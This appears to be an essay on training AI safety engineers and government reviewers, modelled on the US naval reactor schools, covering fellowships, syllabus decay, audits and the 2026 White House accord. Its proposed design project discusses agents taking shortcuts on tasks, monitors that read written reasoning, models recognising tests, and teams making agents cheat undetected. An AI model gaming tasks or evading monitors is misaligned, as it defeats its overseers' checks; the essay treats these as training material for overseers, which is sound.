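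Laboratory fellowships are shorter routes into a single company's research. Anthropic's fellows spend several months on a project with a company mentor, and Anthropic reported that it later hired more than 40 percent of the first group. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better tool for reading the concepts inside a model, which Ayonrinde developed as a fellow. The company released the code and an interactive demonstration, so rivals can use the tool too. But each fellow learns one problem in depth, so two fellows in the same group may have little knowledge in common.

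BlueDot Impact's online courses have reached many more people, several thousand in all. The courses grew out of a reading list that the researcher Richard Ngo compiled in 2021. Participants read a common set of papers and discuss them in small groups. This gives them a shared vocabulary but not the practical skill to find a fault in a training run.

Much less is known about training inside government AI institutes. No public syllabus describes a common course for staff of the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart. Institutes have learned from one another by testing together. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes reported a joint test of one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could change the results. Britain's institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running tests, which companies and other governments use. Common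 software helps standardize testing, as a common examination did for weld inspection, but only if people also agree on which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

None of these programmes closely resembles the Bettis school. They prepare people to do research, while Bettis prepares engineers to judge other people's proposals. Most have no final examination. No published evaluation compares their graduates with similar applicants who did not get a place. MATS and ARENA could learn a good deal by choosing at random among borderline applicants and following both those admitted and those turned away for a few years.

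### How quickly would the syllabus go out of date?

An AI course would need much more frequent revision than the one at Bettis. ARENA's interpretability lessons, for example, include sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a model's activations into recognisable concepts and became popular in late 2023. By March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published disappointing results with them on practical tasks and was giving them less priority. Callum McDougall, who created ARENA, was one of the team members who described the team's change of direction that December.

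Tools can become outdated even faster. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a model's internal activity at one layer affects the words it goes on to produce. The original version averaged measurements from many places in the text, giving very noisy ones the same weight as the rest. By October, other researchers had improved it for the early layers, and Ayonrinde's version had grouped similar measurements and learned to discard the poor ones. The newest version can directly replace the original in existing software. A student who understood why averaging noisy measurements causes problems could switch in an afternoon instead of having to start again like one who had only memorised the steps.

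A syllabus will lack some important facts because nobody has measured them when it is written. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers did not know this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

Lindsey's team now looks for research that will be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If the methods change about that fast, half of what a course teaches about them might be obsolete after a year. An engineer who stayed in a first post for five years, as officers at Naval Reactors commit to do, would finish with about 3 percent of that material still current. The one-year half-life is only a guess, but even if it were two years, less than a fifth would still be current.

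Engineers could therefore learn about statistics, security, the incentives created by rewards and past failures once, in a long course, because these subjects change slowly. They would need short refreshers on particular monitors and training methods, perhaps every six months, from people who currently use them. Bettis had working engineers teach most of its courses for the same reason. Well-chosen cases stay useful longer than tools. Knolls was still teaching its Challenger seminar seven years after it began, and Google's accidental penalty will probably remain instructive after engineers have stopped using the model involved.

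### A design project for AI engineers

Bettis students finish by designing a reactor core to a specification. An AI course could ask teams to train a small, openly available model as a programming agent. The specification might require the agent to complete 70 percent of a set of tasks, and its monitors to catch at least 95 percent of shortcuts while raising false alarms on no more than 1 percent of honest work. These requirements conflict, so teams would have to practice balancing them. More training may help the agent complete more tasks but also teach it new shortcuts, while a stricter monitor may catch more shortcuts but also flag honest work.

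The project could also borrow the stuck-rod rule by requiring the AI agent to stay within limits when its most effective safeguard fails. If a team's best monitor reads written reasoning, the examiners would switch it off and measure what the remaining safeguards catch. A team that relied entirely on written reasoning would then catch no shortcuts, down from at most 63.6 percent if the share left unmentioned matched that at the end of Google's small training run. To pass, the team would need other protection, such as hidden tests of the finished program or limits on which files the agent can change.

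Examiners could plant a fault, such as a grader that secretly reads the reasoning, and see which teams find it before training. Google's case suggests that such a fault can have visible effects even in a small training run, so the exercise might be practical for a class. Teams from different laboratories could then try to make one another's agents cheat undetected, which would give students practice in reviewing other teams' designs.

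A good mark on the AI project would be weaker evidence of safety than a good mark on the Bettis one. A student who calculates that a core will shut down with one control rod stuck can check the answer against well-tested physics, even for conditions nobody has tried. An AI team can show only that its safeguards worked on the tasks and attacks it tested. A larger model might find a shortcut that the small one could not, or recognise that it was being tested. The project could still teach engineers to look for such failures, but passing it would not qualify them to certify a frontier model as safe.

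## Would government-set training give rival AI laboratories common standards?

Nobody appears to have published a plan for a government school that would teach engineers from rival AI laboratories alongside the officials who oversee them, though the writing on national AI projects is scattered and such a plan could exist. The closest proposals borrow other parts of Rickover's system, such as government-owned sites or a single powerful director. The idea of copying the school is therefore an inference from the naval case.

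### Proposals that come close

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes the arrangement closest to the contractor laboratory. Companies would remain free to do low-risk research. Before building a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, a company would have to disclose its plans confidentially and agree to safety tests and outside audits. The largest training runs could take place only in secure, government-owned data centres. For those runs, company staff would work on a government site, as they do at Bettis, though government ownership of the site does not determine who directs the work.

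*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) concerns a single national effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It argues for state involvement partly on security grounds, citing RAND Corporation research that suggests companies may be unable to protect a model from theft by a determined foreign state without government help. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) wanted the Department of Energy to help develop safety and governance for AI, noting that the department already builds and fuels naval reactors.

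Of the proposals, War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* covers training in the most detail. It calls for one naval officer to run the Navy's AI work, with authority over training programmes and over who enters them. But this officer would be responsible for the Navy's own AI-enabled weapons and would have no control over companies like OpenAI. MIT, which taught nuclear engineering to Rickover's officers from 1949, now has an AI programme for naval officers, called 2N6, which also serves the Navy rather than the laboratories.

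The Oak Ridge school is a better model for a mixed class than any of these. Westinghouse, General Electric, power companies, shipyards and Naval Reactors all sent students there, according to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*. In an AI version, the frontier laboratories would send students instead of the companies, and the government's students might come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models.

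### What trained overseers could do

Until recently, limited access held outside testers back more than a lack of training did. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that testers often shared a single connection to a new model, with strict limits on use, and could not finish thorough tests before its release. In October, however, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

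Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. Access alone cannot close that gap, because evaluators also need to know which files matter. For example, an official who had not studied Google's accidental penalty might approve a training run based on a model's written reasoning alone, without asking to see measurements of its solutions.

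A common course would also help officials and engineers use terms in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence the evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. A course could not remove that kind of uncertainty, but it could at least get officials and engineers to agree beforehand on what counts as a shortcut, how many trials a test needs and how many violations a monitor may miss.

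A government can require agencies to use a new term much faster than it can get them to agree on a definition. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Two agencies could follow that order and still measure cheating by the same model in incompatible ways.

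Staff who change jobs could carry a common standard with them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should apply its AI law, gives a small example of such moves. By the time it appeared, one contributor had moved to Anthropic, another had joined the state emergency office that receives companies' incident reports, and an adviser had moved to OpenAI. These are mostly policy specialists, but engineers also move among the laboratories, and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

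Recruitment may spread safety practices even when engineers don't move between laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei may exaggerate, since he is describing his own company's good influence. But if he is even partly right, a few hundred engineers who had all learned never to penalise a model's written reasoning could make it embarrassing for any laboratory to do so.

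### Rival companies without a common customer

Rickover could insist on his standards because the companies had nobody else to sell a submarine reactor to. Yang describes him using the same power as head of the Navy's electrical section during the Second World War, when he pushed manufacturers to build to Navy specifications and even to lend him their best engineers free of charge for long periods. Frontier AI laboratories, by contrast, sell to businesses and the public worldwide, and the US government is only one of their customers. A laboratory could send twenty engineers to a government school and change nothing when they returned. The Knolls laboratory also had engineers from Oak Ridge, but its managers still put other work first.

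The nuclear power industry offers a partial answer. Its companies adopted a common training standard under pressure from their regulator, their insurer and one another, although no single customer required it. The industry also opened its own academy after a senator proposed a government one. A serious proposal for a government AI school might prompt the laboratories to set up their own joint school, even if Congress never passed it.

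That kind of pressure is weak now. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas for legislation have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The politics may shift in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says they could push through an AI bill over the next few years, though the White House might resist it.

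The objection would be much weaker in a joint national project. If the government paid for the training runs and owned the data centres, it would be the customer, and it could refuse to start a run until qualified people had approved it. A school like the one at Bettis therefore suits such a project much better than today's market.

### Secrets, pay and politics

Anthropic let METR's evaluators see a great deal, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely. Laboratories would presumably share even less in a classroom full of their competitors' employees than Anthropic shared with METR, which sells no models.

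A school could avoid much of this problem by teaching from past failures and small open models. That would be enough to establish a common language, but government reviewers would need more because they have to judge the methods a laboratory is using now. After the shared course, they could spend several weeks inside each laboratory, much as new engineers from the Bettis school spend a few weeks at a shipyard. They would then know more about the whole industry than almost anyone else, so the laboratories would all want to hire them.

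Federal rules cap most civil servants' pay at a little under $200,000 a year, and experienced researchers at the leading laboratories can earn several times as much. If the government trained 30 reviewers a year and they stayed for an average of five years, the length of the commitment at Naval Reactors, it would have about 150 of them. If they left after two years, it would have 60, half of them in their first year. Staff moving to companies would spread standards among them, but would leave the government with fewer and less experienced reviewers.

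Finding recruits would probably be easier than keeping them. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests that many people want to work on AI policy. To keep them, the government could require several years' service in return for the training, or match industry salaries as the nuclear industry's institute did. It would also have to deal with reviewers who hoped for a job at the laboratory they were reviewing. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but that would not exclude reviewers who hoped to work there.

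Politicians could also interfere with what the school taught. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required companies training large models to share their safety test results with the government. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, this was the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI development. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A syllabus would be even easier to change, because few people outside the school would notice if an official dropped a lecture that embarrassed a favoured company.

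Naval Reactors has some protection from this because its director normally serves for eight years, longer than a presidential term. An AI school could have a director with a similar term and a board on which the laboratories and independent researchers held some seats. But making it hard for politicians to remove a director would also make it hard to replace one who was wrong, and every laboratory might learn that director's mistakes.

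### One mistake in every laboratory

A shared mistake would be serious because it would affect every laboratory at once. Suppose five laboratories train their staff separately, and each has a 10 percent chance of overlooking a particular flaw in a new training method. If a common course cut that chance to 2 percent, all five would either catch the flaw or miss it together.

| Outcome | Separate training | Common course |
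|---|---|---|
| A given laboratory misses the flaw | 10% | 2% |
| At least one of the five misses it | 41% | 2% |
| All five miss it | 0.001% | 2% |

The common course is about twenty times safer by the measure in the second row and 2,000 times more dangerous by the measure in the third. If one laboratory's mistake could do serious harm around the world, the second row matters most and everyone should want the common course. If laboratories check one another's work closely enough that a flaw gets through only when all of them miss it, the third row matters most.

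The second row is closer to the current situation. Few outsiders can see a laboratory's training methods, let alone stop it from using a bad one, so much of the risk depends on the weakest laboratory. The uniform-error argument against an AI course is therefore weaker than it first appears, though it will grow stronger if outside review improves. The difference between the two columns would also be smaller in practice than in the example. Laboratories already share some mistakes because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff, and a common course would not make their judgement identical.

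A sensible compromise would be to teach all the laboratories the same minimum and train some of the reviewers elsewhere. Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If all three sent their evaluators to the same school, Anthropic would lose part of the benefit of hiring three.

### Which people to teach first

A school's effect would depend heavily on its choice of students. The following numbers are an illustration, apart from the size of the school. Suppose the frontier laboratories together employ 3,000 engineers who train or test models, and that 150 people among them approve training runs and releases. A school that trained 120 people a year, the Oak Ridge school's later enrolment, would need:

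- 3,000 ÷ 120 = 25 years to teach all the engineers
- 150 ÷ 120 = 1.25 years, or 15 months, to teach the people who give approval.

With Yang's figure of about 100 graduates a year, the answers would be 30 years and 18 months.

Staff turnover makes the contrast sharper. If untrained newcomers took over 15 percent of the posts each year, the number of trained engineers in the larger group would level off at 800 (120 ÷ 0.15), or 27 percent of the total, because the group would then lose trained people as fast as the school could supply them. The school could still train everyone in the smaller group in about 17 months, and would then need only 22 or 23 places a year to train the newcomers.

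If the course lasted six months, as at Bettis, the school would take 60 people at a time. A class of only approvers would take 40 percent of them away from their jobs at once, and no laboratory would agree to that. Evening classes, like those Rickover once arranged for Westinghouse's senior officials, would be more realistic for managers.

Government reviewers could attend full-time, and few would be needed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each had six resident evaluators, as Anthropic now has from METR, the total would be 30, or half of one class. The institute also suggests that, with so few laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors.

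The 15-month figure makes the school look more effective than it would be in one respect, because approvers can judge only what reaches them. The engineer who wrote a grader is probably the person best placed to discover that it has been reading a model's reasoning unnoticed, and that engineer would be among the 2,850 people the school would not train. Each laboratory would have to teach those people itself, perhaps through accredited courses like those at nuclear power stations.

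### The measures already under way

Governments and companies are putting much more effort into checking laboratories than into training their staff. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promised four layers of control. Each company first monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

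The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists five commitments. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

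None of the five commitments covers staff training or qualifications. A company can put anyone it likes on the internal team. The minimum standards are also internal, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards. But the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards and best practices, and those meetings would be a natural place to plan a shared course if the companies wanted one.

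Amodei's proposal for legislation would go further than the accord. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the laboratories, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. They do not include staff training. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes closest, calling on governments and industry to set standards for "qualified independent evaluators". This would establish a qualification for evaluators but not for the laboratories' own staff.

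Several states are also moving toward outside audits or testing of AI developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. In July, the Massachusetts Senate passed a measure that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill does not include it, and the measure will lapse unless both chambers agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). In California, a new bill, the Assure Act, would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). It is unclear what qualifications any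 of these states would require of an auditor.

The European Union has come closer to requiring training. In February 2025 its AI Act began requiring companies that build or use AI to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Act let each company decide what to teach, so it produced no common syllabus. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening the requirement.

Audits have a clear advantage over a course because they examine what a laboratory actually did. An engineer may know a rule perfectly and still ignore it when a release is late, and an audit gives that engineer a reason to follow it. But an auditor usually arrives after the decision and needs the same scarce knowledge as a government reviewer. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about a proposed framework in which CAISI would test every frontier model before release. CAISI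 could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the test would matter only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools.

All these measures increase the demand for people who can examine a frontier laboratory, but none provides a school to train them. An examination for auditors might be the easiest place to start. The laboratories could write it jointly, subject to the government's approval, as the Navy's contractors did for inspectors of metal parts. A company could hardly object to a test its own experts had helped write, and auditors who wanted to pass would soon create a demand for courses.

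### A school for several countries

An international AI project would have to decide who could attend its training course. The United States grants security clearances almost exclusively to its own citizens, and its AI laboratories employ many people from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, but a fully classified course would exclude many of the people it would be most important to train.

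An unclassified course could admit students without security clearances, but it would have to leave out subjects such as how foreign spies try to steal models. The school could offer an open course for everyone and a shorter secret one for students with clearances. Countries in a joint project would also have to recognise one another's clearances, which usually takes a formal agreement.

Australia's navy has already sent people through another country's nuclear schools. In 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership, under which Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. American law tightly restricts information about naval reactors, and before AUKUS the United States had shared it only with Britain. An agreement extending it to Australia took effect in February 2022. The first three Australian officers graduated from the Nuclear Power School in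 Charleston in July 2023, then trained at a prototype reactor and the American submarine school, and joined American submarines in 2024. By 2025 more than 100 Australians had entered the American training pipeline.

The Australians took the American course without negotiating the syllabus. They spoke the same language as their instructors, and their government had shared intelligence with Washington for decades. Australia wanted to buy American submarines, which gave it a strong reason to accept American standards. There is no public evidence that any Australian has attended the Bettis school. In 2024 Australia passed a law to create its own regulator for naval nuclear safety, since it could not leave that responsibility with the country that trained its crews. The case shows that a close ally's sailors can meet another navy's standard, but rival laboratories would first have to agree on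 one.

China would be a far harder partner. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and mentions White House steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A joint school for American and Chinese engineers is very unlikely while each government fears that the other will steal its models. But even to use a hotline, the two governments would need an agreed vocabulary. The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so an official in Beijing who reports an AI *anquan* problem might mean that a model disobeyed its developers or that a thief copied it. The governments could begin by agreeing on definitions for a few dozen such terms and illustrating each with an incident that both have already made public.
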